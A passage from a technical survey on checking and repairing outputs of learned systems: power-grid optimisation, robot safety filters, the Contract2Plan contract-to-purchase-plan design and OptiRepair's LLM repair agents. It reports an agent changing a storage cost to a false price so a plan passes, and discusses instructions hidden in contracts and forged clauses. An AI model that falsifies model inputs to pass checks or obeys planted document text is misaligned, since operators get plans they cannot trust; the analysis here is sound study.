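The program first rescales the settings to make megawatts and voltages comparable. It then uses the gradient ∇ψ, which measures how the score ψ changes with each setting, to compute the shortest step that would bring ψ to zero if ψ were linear. For the 5 MW surplus in the two-generator example, ψ is 5 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the step subtracts 2.5 MW from each generator, exactly as projection does. On a real grid, one step rarely brings ψ exactly to zero, so the program repeats the calculation up to 40 times before reporting failure.

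Afrin and Ardakanian trained the networks on a 14-bus grid with loads within 10% of normal, then tested them on 1,000 cases in each of five scenarios. DeepOPF predicts some settings and reconstructs the others, PINN includes the grid's physics in its training, and *FSNet* (2025) has its own step for reducing violations. Before the added correction, the percentage of feasible outputs was:

| Scenario | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
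|---|---|---|---|
| Normal loads | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Extreme weather | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Light load | 0 | 0 | 94.6 |
| Load shifted between areas | 50.9 | 7.5 | 99.5 |
| Heavy load | 79.2 | 0 | 99.9 |

After correction, every output in every scenario was feasible. Each case took 64 to 70 milliseconds on average, including the check, compared with 220 for a conventional solver. The corrected settings cost 1% to 10% more than the best settings found in five solver runs from different starting points. Settings from a single solver run cost 13% more than that best, so the correction did not make the settings unusually expensive, even though it ignores cost.

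The program accepts only settings that pass the check, even if the network or the gradient steps work poorly. It may not find any in 40 attempts. A 14-bus grid is very small, but Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, found a similar pattern on larger grids. On a 118-bus grid, the prediction error of the top-ranked AC network rose from 0.3% to 87% under heavy load. In such conditions, feasibility came mostly from correcting the predictions afterwards.

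### When a solver finds no solution

A solver can use a Farkas certificate to prove that a linear program is infeasible. Solvers for the AC equations usually search locally, making small changes that reduce the violation until no small change helps. They can stop without finding a solution even if one exists.

A local search for a solution to x³ − 3x = 3 that starts at x = −1.5 moves to x = −1, where the left side is 2 and the violation is 1. Any small step from there increases the violation, so the search stops, even though x ≈ 2.10 solves the equation.

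The feasible set of a power grid can also have separate pieces. *Accurate Linear Cutting-Plane Relaxations for ACOPF* (2023) describes a grid with two buses and only two feasible points. Both points involve irrational numbers, so a computer cannot confirm them using exact fractions, as it can with the solution of a linear program.

*PowerModels.jl* (2017), which presents a software package for grid optimisation, recommends using a convex relaxation to prove infeasibility. This is a looser version of the problem whose feasible set is convex and contains every solution to the original, so if the relaxation is infeasible, the original is too. Because the set is convex, a local search cannot get stuck in the same way. The relaxation is used only for this proof, and nobody acts on its solution.

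For example, suppose x must lie between −2 and 2. Then x³ is at most 8 and −3x is at most 6, so x³ − 3x is at most 14, and x³ − 3x = 20 has no solution in that range. The equation x³ − 3x = 3 has no solution there either, because the true maximum is 2, but the bound of 14 is too loose to prove it.

Proving that one proposed setting is infeasible can rule out many others. If the nearest point in the relaxed feasible set is a distance R from the proposal, every setting closer than R to the proposal is also infeasible. *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* (2019) excludes a larger region by using a flat boundary instead of a sphere.

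A failed restoration therefore means "unknown" unless a relaxation proves infeasibility. The check should reject the proposal either way. If the result is "unknown", it makes sense to try other starting points or a full solver. If infeasibility is proved, more searching is pointless and the operator needs more generation or less demand.

### Networks with built-in constraints

Projection can also be the last layer of the network. *Pinet* (2025) uses such a layer for convex feasible sets, so the network's outputs satisfy the constraints by design. Training then improves the corrected output, which is the one the system will use.

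However, projection can make different infeasible outputs look the same during training. Suppose the two generators may supply at most 150 MW in total. The outputs (95, 60) and (97, 62) both project to (92.5, 57.5), so a score computed from the corrected output is the same for both, even though the first was closer to the limit. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) maps outputs into the interior of the feasible set instead of projecting infeasible ones onto its boundary.

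For many nonlinear constraints, the projection has no closed-form formula. *HardNet++* (2026) repeatedly projects onto linear approximations of the constraints. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) instead proves a bound on the largest violation. If the network can exceed a line's limit by at most 2 MW, training it with a limit 2 MW lower keeps the line's flow within the real limit.

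Enforcing constraints within the network still takes computing time. In tests by Afrin and Ardakanian, *FSNet* was by far the most reliable network before correction, but it took 64 milliseconds per case, about twice as long as the other two. With correction included, all three took about the same time. FSNet also failed in 5.4% of the light-load cases, so it still needed a final check.

The trade-off is clearer on a large grid. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, trained a network to adjust the solution of a simpler, linear model of the grid. During training, an optimisation step moved each output to a nearby point that satisfied the AC equations and all the limits, and the network learned to need smaller moves. The average results for 100 test cases on a 9,241-bus grid were:

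| Method | Time | Extra cost | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 8 s | – | All |
| Network with restoration | 5 s | 0.07% | All |
| Network without restoration | 0.2 s | 0.60% | All except some reactive-power limits |

Without restoration, the network was 40 times as fast as the solver. Requiring every limit to hold reduced this to 1.6 times. The largest violation in each case without restoration averaged 0.66 in the grid's units, or 66 megavars of reactive power. The mean violation was only about 0.0002 because most of the thousands of limits held. Chen and colleagues also tried to train DC3 on this grid, but its early predictions were so poor that the equations could not be solved. DC3 worked only after they first trained it using voltages from true AC solutions.

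### Filtering a robot's commands

A robot needs a new command many times a second, and a command that causes no collision now may make one unavoidable later. A control barrier function h measures how far the robot is from danger, with h ≥ 0 meaning safe. The filter does not let h fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, a robot 2 m from the wall may approach at no more than 1 m/s. When a network proposes 3 m/s, the filter computes the speed v that minimises (v − 3)² subject to v ≤ 0.5h. The result is 1 m/s. This is projection again, but onto the set of permitted commands. The filter repeats it at every time step, and at 1 m from the wall the limit falls to 0.5 m/s. If the robot starts 2 m away and always moves at the limit, its distance after t seconds is 2e^(−0.5t), which never reaches zero.

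For a robot with several joints, each obstacle typically adds a linear constraint on the command, so the problem stays small. But the result assumes the robot adjusts its speed continuously. If it instead holds the first command of 1 m/s, it hits the wall after two seconds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, warns that continuous-time guarantees do not automatically extend to sampled or delayed execution.

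The filter therefore has to finish within each control period, so its slowest run matters more than its average. For an electric motor drive that needs a command every 150 microseconds, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-case time of 28.

The constraints can also conflict. Suppose an obstacle 2 m away approaches at 4 m/s. The rule allows the gap to close at only 1 m/s, so the robot would have to reverse at 3 m/s. If it can reverse at only 2 m/s, no command satisfies the rule. Adding a slack of 1 m/s allows the robot to reverse at full speed, but no longer guarantees that it avoids a collision. The gap closes at 2 m/s, so the obstacle reaches the robot after one second unless the obstacle slows down or turns. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, acknowledge the same limit for their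 robot-arm filter.

### Results on a learned robot arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) tests a barrier filter on π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The filter models the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and keeps them away from a sixth ellipsoid enclosing a hazard, such as a glass. It estimates the hazard's shape once from camera and depth images, then tracks the hazard's movement.

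In simulations with six patterns of hazard motion, the hazard was disturbed in 27.3% of runs with the filter and 65.6% without it. Task success was 61.4% with the filter and 62.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The barrier calculation took 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of steps, well within the 50-millisecond control period. On a physical arm, contact occurred in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

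Better perception would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In one of the six patterns, the collision rate was 22.4% with the camera estimates and still 18.4% when the filter had the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter does not cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the other parts move.

The filter also has a poor fallback, because it executes the network's original command when its constraints conflict. In the example with the approaching obstacle, the robot would drive forward at 3 m/s and collide in about 0.3 seconds, whereas reversing would delay the collision to one second. The slack version is better here, as long as the system treats any slack as a warning that the guarantee no longer holds.

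Wilkinson and colleagues' filter protects the whole arm and any object it holds. In their simulations, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success from 49.1% to 55.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Agarwal and Raghunathan, who count collisions differently. An earlier filter, which protects only the end of the arm, avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs but completed 68.1% of tasks. The two filters completed tasks without a collision about equally often, because the fuller protection also stopped some movements that the task needed.

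### When the physical model is wrong

All these methods check outputs against a model of the grid or robot. A line's real capacity may be lower than the value in the model, or an obstacle may be closer than the sensor indicates. The solver can then correctly confirm that an output is in the extracted feasible set E, as in the transfer example, even though acting on it takes the machine outside the true feasible set T.

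Conservative repair helps when a designer can bound the error. If a distance reading of 2 m could be off by 0.5 m, the filter can assume 1.5 m and limit the speed to 0.75 m/s. Choosing the margin is difficult. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied filters that predict a robot's motion with a model learned from data. They set a margin to cover 95% of the model's prediction errors under the controller that had collected the data. For some newly trained drone controllers, it covered only 3%. The original controller had varied its actions so little that the model was accurate only near those actions. Collecting data with more varied actions raised typical coverage to between 88% and 96%.

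With the improved models, no run on six simulated balancing and flying tasks violated a constraint that the filter protected. Without a filter, the same learning method violated at least one of these constraints in up to 58% of runs. But when Kushwaha and Biron made the drone 5% heavier in the three-dimensional tasks, it broke the minimum-altitude limit in every run. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's equations for the original weight made no difference. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of that.

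Larger margins reduced these failures to between 0% and 16% of the heavier drone's runs. Kushwaha and Biron chose the margins with a statistical test that needs no accurate model. They run a fixed controller 300 times and accept it if at most 8 runs are unsafe. A controller whose true risk per run is above 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing. This guarantee covers only conditions like those in the test, so someone still has to anticipate a heavier drone and test for it.

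In *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, the controller can also use real-time grid measurements instead of calculated power flows, so it responds to the grid's actual state. Measurements cannot help with a limit that nobody has encoded. In the three-dimensional drone tasks, the controllers that never broke a protected constraint still exceeded other limits, such as those on speed and angle, in 6.3% and 12.6% of time steps.

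A robot's constraints can depend on a language model. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, a vision-language model names the object that the arm must avoid. In 6 of 624 runs, it gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object. The optimisation cannot detect this error because it contains only the position and shape of the named object.

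## Purchasing terms read from contracts: Contract2Plan

A supplier's minimum order is recorded only in documents, unlike a generator's power output, which engineers can measure. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), a manufacturer in the chemical industry typically has thousands of contracts. Addenda change the terms from time to time, and some terms apply to only one site or season.

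*Contract2Plan* (Sahil Agarwal, 2026) proposes a design for planning purchases using terms read from contracts. A language model extracts the terms, code converts them into a mixed-integer program, and a series of checks determines whether the company can use the resulting plan. For at least some kinds of clause, a theorem gives conditions under which the extracted feasible set E lies inside the true feasible set T.

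### From an addendum to typed data

Agarwal illustrates the design with an invented document, Addendum No. 3, which takes effect on 1 May 2025. It covers one supplier's deliveries of one part to a site called MX-01:

- minimum order: 150 units per order line, falling to 100 for the rest of a quarter once volume in that quarter reaches 600
- lead time: 6 weeks, or 10 weeks for orders placed from August to October
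- price: $12.00 a unit for 100 to 149 units and $11.30 for 150 to 299, with a further discount for larger orders
- cap: the supplier may limit shipments to 250 units a month

The system searches the company's contracts, addenda, emails and catalogues for each term. A keyword search finds part numbers and exact phrases, and a search by meaning finds paraphrases such as "minimum purchase". Agarwal recommends storing each clause with its heading. The effective date appears only at the top of the addendum, so without the heading the minimum of 150 would seem to apply at all times.

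The language model then fills in a fixed set of fields, each with a value, its unit, the conditions under which it applies, a confidence score and a pointer to the supporting lines. The field for the minimum order may be empty only if a document states that there is no minimum. If it could be empty in other cases, an overlooked clause would look the same as a nonexistent one, and a missing constraint can only enlarge E.

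An ordinary program converts the units, which takes some care. If the plan uses months, a lead time of 6 weeks has to be rounded up to two months. If it uses weeks, the cap of 250 units a month has to limit the total across the weeks of each month. Applying the full cap to each week would allow about 1,000 units a month. Dividing it by four would allow only 62.5 units a week, which is below the minimum order, so the company could never order anything.

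### The plan as a mixed-integer program

Under the addendum, an order must be either zero or between 150 and 250 units. A linear program cannot express this gap, because the average of two feasible plans is always feasible in a linear program, and the average of 0 and 150 is 75. Contract2Plan therefore adds an on-off variable z for each possible order x:

- minimum: x ≥ 150z
- switch: x ≤ Mz
- cap: x ≤ 250

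When z is 0, the second constraint forces x to zero. When z is 1, the first requires at least 150 units. M can be any number at least as large as the largest possible order. Here 250 is enough, and a much larger value could cause the rounding errors described earlier.

Price tiers also use on-off variables. If u₁ selects the $12.00 price and u₂ the $11.30 price, the constraints are u₁ + u₂ = z and x ≥ 100u₁ + 150u₂. The solver can then choose the lower price only for an order of at least 150 units. Like any extracted constraint, this one can be wrong if the language model misreads the contract. If it read the 150-unit threshold as 100, the plan could price an order of 100 units at $11.30 each, and the invoice would be $70 higher than expected.

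The full model also covers stock, production, shipping and the bill of materials, which lists the parts that go into each product. One late part can stop production of every product that uses it. The company can make emergency purchases, so the plan can still meet demand when a contract supplier cannot deliver in time.

### Four layers of checks

The first layer checks the form of the data. Supplier and part numbers must match the company's records, dates must make sense, and price thresholds must rise from one tier to the next. These checks would catch an order for an unknown part but not a minimum of 150 misread as 100.

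In the second layer, the system checks that the cited lines support each value. A program can easily confirm that "150" appears in the line, but deciding whether the line applies to this part and site requires interpretation, which can fail in the same way as extraction can. If a value has no support, the system searches again, and if that fails it asks a person. It does not drop the value, because that would remove a constraint.

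The third layer checks for disagreements between documents by grouping values that concern the same supplier, part, term, site and period. To resolve a disagreement, the system prefers the later effective date, then explicit wording about what amends what, and finally the more authoritative type of document. A signed addendum ranks above a master agreement, which ranks above an email. If these rules don't resolve the disagreement, the system takes the strictest value or abstains, depending on the kind of clause.

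Finally, the solver tests whether any plan satisfies all the constraints. If none does, it uses an IIS or minimum slack to locate the conflict, and the system searches for the conflicting terms again, re-extracts them and rebuilds the model. If the conflict remains after a fixed number of rounds, the system asks a person a narrow question, such as which addendum governs the minimum order for a part after a certain date.

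A plan that passes comes with "decision cards", which list the constraints that determined each order and the contract lines those constraints came from. If the cards show that every minimum order comes from an old master agreement, a reviewer has good reason to ask whether the search missed an addendum.

### Which clauses allow a cautious guess

Agarwal divides clauses into three classes according to what a program can safely do when documents disagree:

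| Class | Examples | Action when the documents disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A: limits with a known strict direction | Minimum order, lead time, cap, minimum time between orders | Take the strictest value |
| B: eligibility rules | Price tiers | Enforce the threshold, and ask a person if it is unclear |
| C: exceptions and approvals | Penalties with exceptions, carve-outs, substitute parts | Do not merge; ask a person |

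No single number can serve as the strict reading of a penalty with nested exceptions. The safe default for a substitute part is to forbid it until the system finds evidence of approval.

The reduced minimum order in the addendum lies between these classes. Contract2Plan can encode the condition, keep the minimum at 150, or ask a person. Keeping 150 costs the buyer nothing here if both clauses count units by the month in which they ship, unless the supplier decides not to apply its cap. The supplier ships at most 500 units in the first two months of a quarter. The first order in the third month must still be at least 150 units, which leaves at most 100 under that month's cap. The buyer could order those 100 separately at the reduced minimum, but a single order of 250 would bring the same quantity at a lower price.

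The classification works only if the language model extracts the exception. If the model drops the sentence about August to October, the lead time is recorded as 6 weeks all year. That looks like an ordinary limit, so nothing prompts the system to abstain.

### The conservative merge and its proof

When Contract2Plan cannot establish which document governs a class A limit, it uses the conservative merge, which takes the largest minimum order, the longest lead time, the longest interval between orders and the smallest cap. If a master agreement sets a minimum of 100 and an addendum sets 150, the merged minimum is 150. An order of 200 satisfies both documents, so the company does not need to know which one applies.

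By the theorem, any plan feasible under the merged values is also feasible under the true class A constraints if two assumptions hold. The first, coverage, is that the true value of each term is among the candidates the system collected. The second, monotonicity, is that any plan feasible under a stricter value is also feasible under a looser one.

To prove it, let F(c) be the set of plans that satisfy a given clause when its value is c. Let c* be the true value and ĉ the merged value.

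1. The merge picks the strictest candidate, so ĉ is at least as strict as every candidate.
2. By coverage, c* is one of the candidates, so ĉ is at least as strict as c*.
3. By monotonicity, F(ĉ) ⊆ F(c*).
4. This holds for every clause. A plan that satisfies all the merged clauses therefore satisfies all the true ones, so E ⊆ T.

Step 2 holds if one candidate is at least as strict as the true value, which is a weaker condition than Agarwal assumes. Misreading 150 as 160 therefore does not invalidate the guarantee, but only makes the check reject some orders that the contract allows.

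The theorem adds little when a term occurs in only one document, because there is one candidate and the merge changes nothing. It then guarantees only that the plan is safe if the model read the term correctly or too strictly. The merge helps when the documents contain several values and the correct one is among them; in other cases, the guarantee depends on coverage.

### When the strict clause is missing

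Suppose the search finds the master agreement, with its minimum of 100 units, but misses the addendum. The only candidate is 100, so the system approves an order of 120. The supplier, whose true minimum is 150, ships and charges for 150. All four layers can pass this plan, because the value has the right form, is supported by a line in the agreement, conflicts with nothing and leaves the problem feasible.

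Coverage can also fail when the search finds the right clause but the language model overlooks or misreads it. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on the full text of 510 commercial contracts, asking for 41 types of clause. The models missed between 4.5% and 18.0% of the clauses that were present, and reported between 7.7% and 19.1% of the absent ones as present. Gemini 3 Flash missed the fewest and invented the most, while Llama 3.3 70B invented the fewest and missed the most, including 52.8% of the numeric clauses. In *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the rate of wrong "no related clause" answers ranged from 1.1% to 7.2% for four proprietary models and reached 30.6% for one open model. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are probably out of date.

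Searching for the clause adds another source of error. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which tests systems that retrieve legal passages and answer questions from them, attributes most of their invented answers to retrieval failures.

Collecting more passages can improve coverage, but it also makes the merged value more likely to be too strict. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 5% chance of yielding a stricter value than the true one. With ten such passages and independent errors, the merged value is too strict about 40% of the time. Aiming for high coverage can bring in many irrelevant passages. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), Tekin ran an older extraction model with a target of finding 90% of the relevant passages. It returned a "minimum commitment" passage for all 70 test contracts that contained no such commitment.

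One could also try to measure coverage instead of assuming it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses test data to calibrate sets of supporting and contradicting passages, so that each set includes the relevant evidence with at least a chosen probability. For contracts, this would require a calibration sample that resembles the company's own documents. The probability would also have to be very high. If a plan depends on 20 clauses and each has a 5% chance of missing evidence, the chances of failure could add up to 100%, leaving no guarantee for the whole plan. Guaranteeing 95% for the plan, without assuming that the failures are independent, would require 99.75% for each clause.

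A simpler test is to check the addendum numbers for gaps. A company that holds Addendum No. 3 but not Nos. 1 and 2 knows that documents are missing, but it cannot tell from the numbering whether there is a No. 4.

### When a longer lead time is not stricter

Minimum orders and caps restrict the order, so a stricter value only removes options. Lead time instead affects when stock arrives. Planning for the longest lead time is safe if storage is unlimited, because an early delivery does no harm. It may not be safe if storage is limited, because stock that arrives early could exceed the limit.

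Suppose a site starts with 80 units, uses 40 a month and can store at most 80 at the end of any month. It orders 100 units in month 1. One document gives a lead time of one month and another gives two, so the delivery arrives in month 2 or month 3:

| Arrival | Stock after month 1 | After month 2 | After month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Month 2 | 40 | 100 | 60 |

The conservative merge uses a lead time of two months and accepts the order. If the true lead time is one month, the site ends month 2 with 20 units more than it can store. Both lead times are among the candidates, so coverage holds, but the theorem's guarantee fails because monotonicity does not hold.

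A safer rule requires the plan to work under every candidate lead time. An order of 80 units passes because the site meets demand in both cases, ending month 2 with 80 units if the delivery is early and none if it is late. The program needs a separate set of stock variables for each candidate, all linked to the same orders. This makes the model larger, but nobody has to decide in advance which lead time is stricter. The rule is still reliable only if the true lead time is among the candidates.

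### Tightening and loosening

Contract2Plan uses a conservative merge to tighten constraints and a slack calculation to measure how far someone would have to loosen them. Confusing the two would be dangerous.

Suppose the site needs 300 units in one month and has no other source. One document caps shipments at 400 and another at 250, and it is unclear which governs. The merge step uses 250, and the solver reports that no plan exists. Minimising slack shows that raising the cap by 50 units would make a plan possible. A program that applied this as a repair would raise the cap to 300 and approve an order for that amount. If the true cap is 250, the supplier will ship 250 and the site will be 50 units short. The slack figure is a good reason to ask the supplier for 50 more units, but it is not evidence that the contract allows them.

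Agarwal's pseudocode lists the conservative merge among the repairs for an infeasible plan. Tightening monotone constraints never adds a solution, so this repair could appear to work only where monotonicity fails. In the storage example, changing the lead time from one month to two makes an order of 100 pass the check, although the order may overfill the warehouse.

The other repair, extracting the disputed terms again, can approve a bad plan by chance, because the system rereads terms when the plan is infeasible and stops when it becomes feasible. Suppose the contract makes the plan impossible, and each rereading has an independent 5% chance of producing a looser value that removes the conflict. After five rereadings, the chance of approving the bad plan is 23%. Keeping all the earlier readings as candidates for the merge would prevent this, but a single overly strict reading would then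 block the plan until a person removed that reading.

### What misreadings cost

Agarwal estimates the cost of extraction errors with a three-period example and a larger simulation. In the example, a company needs 50 units in each of three periods and starts with none. A contract supplier charges $10 a unit with a minimum order of 100, emergency purchases cost $20 a unit, and storage costs 10 cents per unit per period. The true lead time is two periods, but the language model extracts one. The total costs of the sensible plans are:

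| Plan | Lead time of one period | Lead time of two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Make only emergency purchases | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Order 100 in period 1 | $2,005 | $3,005 |
| Order 100 in period 2 | $3,005 | $4,000 |

The misinformed planner in Agarwal's example costs the company $5, not $995. A planner who believes that the lead time is one period would order in period 1, because that seems to cost only $2,005. The order then arrives a period late, and the company pays $3,005. The true optimum is $3,000, with no contract order. Agarwal gets $995 by having the planner order in period 2 and taking the difference between $4,000 and $3,005.

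The opposite error is far more expensive here. If the true lead time is one period and the system assumes two, it makes only emergency purchases and pays $3,000 instead of $2,005, a loss that also happens to be $995. The conservative merge would count this reading as safe, in the sense that the plan complies with the contract, but the theorem does not limit the cost of a compliant plan.

The simulation uses 500 randomly generated purchasing problems, each covering five periods. A program reads the minimum order as one step too low 30% of the time and one step too high 10% of the time. It reads the lead time as one period too short 25% of the time and one period too long 10% of the time. Agarwal chose these rates rather than measuring them on contracts. The program tries all 59,049 possible order schedules, picks the cheapest under the misread terms, and calculates what that schedule would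 cost under the true terms. If an order is below the true minimum, the supplier raises it to the minimum and charges for the full amount. If a delivery is late, the company makes emergency purchases.

In 16.6% of the problems, the schedule included an order below the true minimum. The average loss compared with the best schedule was $142.33, or 5.4% of the average optimal cost. The median loss was zero, the 99th percentile was $1,569.61 and the maximum was $2,242.22. Most misreadings therefore cost little or nothing, but a few are expensive. Agarwal's breakdown by type of error can be combined into four groups:

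| Misreading | Problems | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | $0 |
| Too loose only | 177 | $331 |
| Too strict only | 46 | $181 |
| One term too loose, the other too strict | 12 | $358 |

Loose readings cost more on average, which supports preferring strict ones. But strict readings still cost the company $181, because it bought at emergency prices when the contract supplier could have delivered. In the four problems where both terms were read too strictly, the average loss was about $700, the highest of any combination, though four cases are too few to support a conclusion.

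Agarwal describes these losses as relative to "verified planning", but the simulation never runs the verifier. It compares faulty extraction with perfect knowledge of the contract, so it shows the savings possible with a perfect check rather than with Contract2Plan. Each problem has only one reading of each term and no text, so the verifier would have no multiple readings to merge and no evidence to check.

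The feasibility check would not help in the simulation either. The company can always meet demand through emergency purchases, so every problem has a solution however badly the program misreads the terms. An emergency purchase acts as slack on the demand constraint, with the extra price as its weight. The full Contract2Plan model also includes emergency purchases, so its solver could return an expensive plan based on a misread contract instead of reporting infeasibility. A limit on emergency purchases, or a warning when they exceed the usual amount, would reveal some of these errors.

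### Which document is newest

Contract2Plan uses the merge only when its precedence rules fail to settle a disagreement. If those rules pick the wrong document, they discard the strict value before the merge can use it. Coverage therefore has to hold both after the search and after the precedence rules are applied.

The first rule is that a later effective date wins, so the dates have to be right. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five large commercial models on 24 contracts. Their F1 scores for effective dates ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrong answers. The scoring did not convert between date formats, so it may have counted some correct dates as wrong. Lincoln and colleagues work for a legal software company and were testing its own model. They list amendments and addenda among the documents still to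 be covered.

A language model given correct dates may still fail to infer that older evidence no longer applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that a single outdated document led GPT-5.5 to abandon 74 of 83 medical answers it had given correctly without the document. In a separate test on four open models, changing only the date of the question had a modest effect. When the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, one of the larger models switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Ranking documents partly by recency reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

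A company might instead keep a record of which document replaced which, and have a language model review the result. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards. The models reviewed answers that cited a replaced standard, using excerpts from both the old and the new standard. With only the excerpts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. It caught 1 when also given a record that lacked the replacement and so listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. A warning that the record was incomplete brought Gemini back to 22, but also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer one had updated without replacing.

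Addendum No. 3 changes some terms for one site and leaves the rest of the master agreement in force. Contract2Plan avoids the worst confusion by comparing individual terms that have the same scope, rather than whole documents.

*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) describes a stricter way to handle amendments. Its contract language stores each version of a clause with a start and end date, allows only one version to be active on any date, and lets only the latest version omit its end date. Before entering the new minimum of 150, someone would have to end the old minimum of 100 on 30 April 2025. This makes every replacement an explicit decision that a reviewer can check, although the dates can still be wrong.

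### Tampered documents

Procurement files come from many people outside the company, and Agarwal treats them as untrusted. The system handles retrieved text only as data, so an instruction hidden in a contract should not trigger an action. A forged clause is harder to stop because it has the right form and comes with its own supporting line, so it can pass the first two layers.

What happens next depends on how the system settles the disagreement. Suppose the genuine minimum is 150 and somebody adds a forged document for the same part and site:

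| Forged document | Minimum if the strictest value wins | Minimum if the newest document wins |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 50, later date | 150 | 50 |
| Minimum of 5,000, later date | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Minimum of 5,000, earlier date | 5,000 | 150 |

A forged clause that loosens a term has no effect on the conservative merge. But Contract2Plan applies its date rule first, so a forged addendum with a later date takes precedence and the merge never runs. Even without forgery, the order of the rules, taken literally, could let a recent email override an older signed addendum, because the type of document matters only if the dates and wording don't settle which term applies.

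A forged strict clause can harm the company under either rule. With a minimum of 5,000 and a cap of 250, the only feasible order is zero. The plan then complies with the genuine contract, but the company has to buy elsewhere, which may be what a rival supplier wants. The solver would report no conflict as long as emergency purchases were available.

Agarwal recommends keeping signatures, version data and access logs for the documents. The system could also apply a new document at once if it tightens a term, but wait for a person to confirm it if it loosens one. This would stop the forged minimum of 50 but would also delay genuine reductions. A forged clause that tightens a term would still take effect, so a person should also review unusually large changes in either direction.

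None of these measures would detect that somebody had removed the latest addendum from the files. To find out, the company would have to ask the supplier for a list of the amendments in force.

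## Letting a model or a user loosen requirements: OptiRepair and travel planning

Contract2Plan's conservative merge only tightens constraints, so it cannot resolve a conflict. Getting a feasible plan requires correcting or loosening a constraint. In *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026), a language model edits the problem until the solver finds a solution. Other systems propose changes and let the user decide.

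### Supply chain models with planted errors

Ao and colleagues generated 976 linear programs for planning stock in supply chains of two to five stages, such as a retailer, a warehouse and a factory. Each stage orders from the one above it, up to a fixed capacity per period. One constraint for each stage and period tracks its stock:

stock − backlog = previous stock − previous backlog + deliveries − demand

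The retailer's demand comes from customers, and demand at every other stage is whatever the stage below orders. The solver minimises the total cost of storage and late deliveries over 12 to 24 periods.

To create a test problem, a program starts with a feasible plan and inserts one of ten kinds of error. It first caps the backlog and the factory's supply. Without these caps, a stage that could not meet demand would deliver late, so many errors would raise the cost without making the problem infeasible. Emergency purchases have a similar effect in Contract2Plan. The program then confirms that the solver reports infeasibility and that undoing the error fixes the problem. Errors in storage costs are an exception, because they leave the problem feasible but lead to a bad plan.

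The agent receives a description of the intended model, the faulty code and the solver's status. It can request an IIS, check a constraint's slack, relax or drop constraints, and change limits or costs. It has 20 steps to make the problem feasible. In a second phase, a program checks whether the plan makes operational sense, using up to five tests:

- stock stability: the standard deviation of a stage's stock is at most twice its average
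- order amplification: the variance of a stage's orders is at most three times that of customer demand
- stock location: the retailer does not hold a sizeable stock while the other stages hold almost none
- costs: storage does not get more expensive towards the factory, and the costs in the objective match the specified ones
- order swings: the largest change between consecutive orders is less than five times the average order

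If the plan fails a test, the agent receives an explanation and can try again, up to three times.

### One repair

In an example with three stages and 16 periods, the retailer can order at most 20 units per period, but average demand is 45. The backlog therefore grows by about 25 units a period until it reaches its cap. The IIS contains the retailer's capacity limits and stock balances for several periods. The agent compares 20 with 45, concludes that the capacity is wrong and relaxes it by 50 units. The solver then finds a plan that costs $12,487.

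This plan fails a check because the retailer holds 45.2 units, at a storage cost of $8 each, while the warehouse holds only 12.3 units at $3 each. The agent then changes the retailer's storage cost in the objective from $8 to $3. The solver finds a plan that costs $11,832 and passes all five checks.

The second change is a mistake. Storage at the retailer still costs $8, and the new total is lower only because the model uses a false price. By its written definition, the cost check should have rejected it because the objective no longer matches the specified costs.

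The first change is right only because the low capacity was a planted error. If a real retailer could receive no more than 20 units per period, the same change would produce a plan nobody could carry out. None of the five checks compares the new capacity with the real one.

### Results

Ao and colleagues tested 22 general-purpose models, most of them commercial, on 284 of the problems. On average, these models restored feasibility in 27.6% of cases. The researchers also trained two pipelines of small models, with 8 billion parameters each, and both restored feasibility in 97.2% of cases.

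On the full criterion, which also requires the plan to pass the operational checks, the better trained pipeline reached 81.7%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared the best result among the general models, at 42.2%, and the average was 21.3%. The results on the full criterion varied greatly with the type of error:

| Planted error | Checks used | GPT-5.2 | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand overstated | Stability, location, costs | 7% | 85% |
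| Wrong lead time | Stability, location, costs | 42% | 65% |
| Impossible stock level | Stability, location, costs | 73% | 97% |
| Capacity too low | Stability, location, costs | 39% | 61% |
| Minimum order above supply | Stability, location, costs | 57% | 96% |
| Demand from the wrong period | Stability, location, costs | 7% | 87% |
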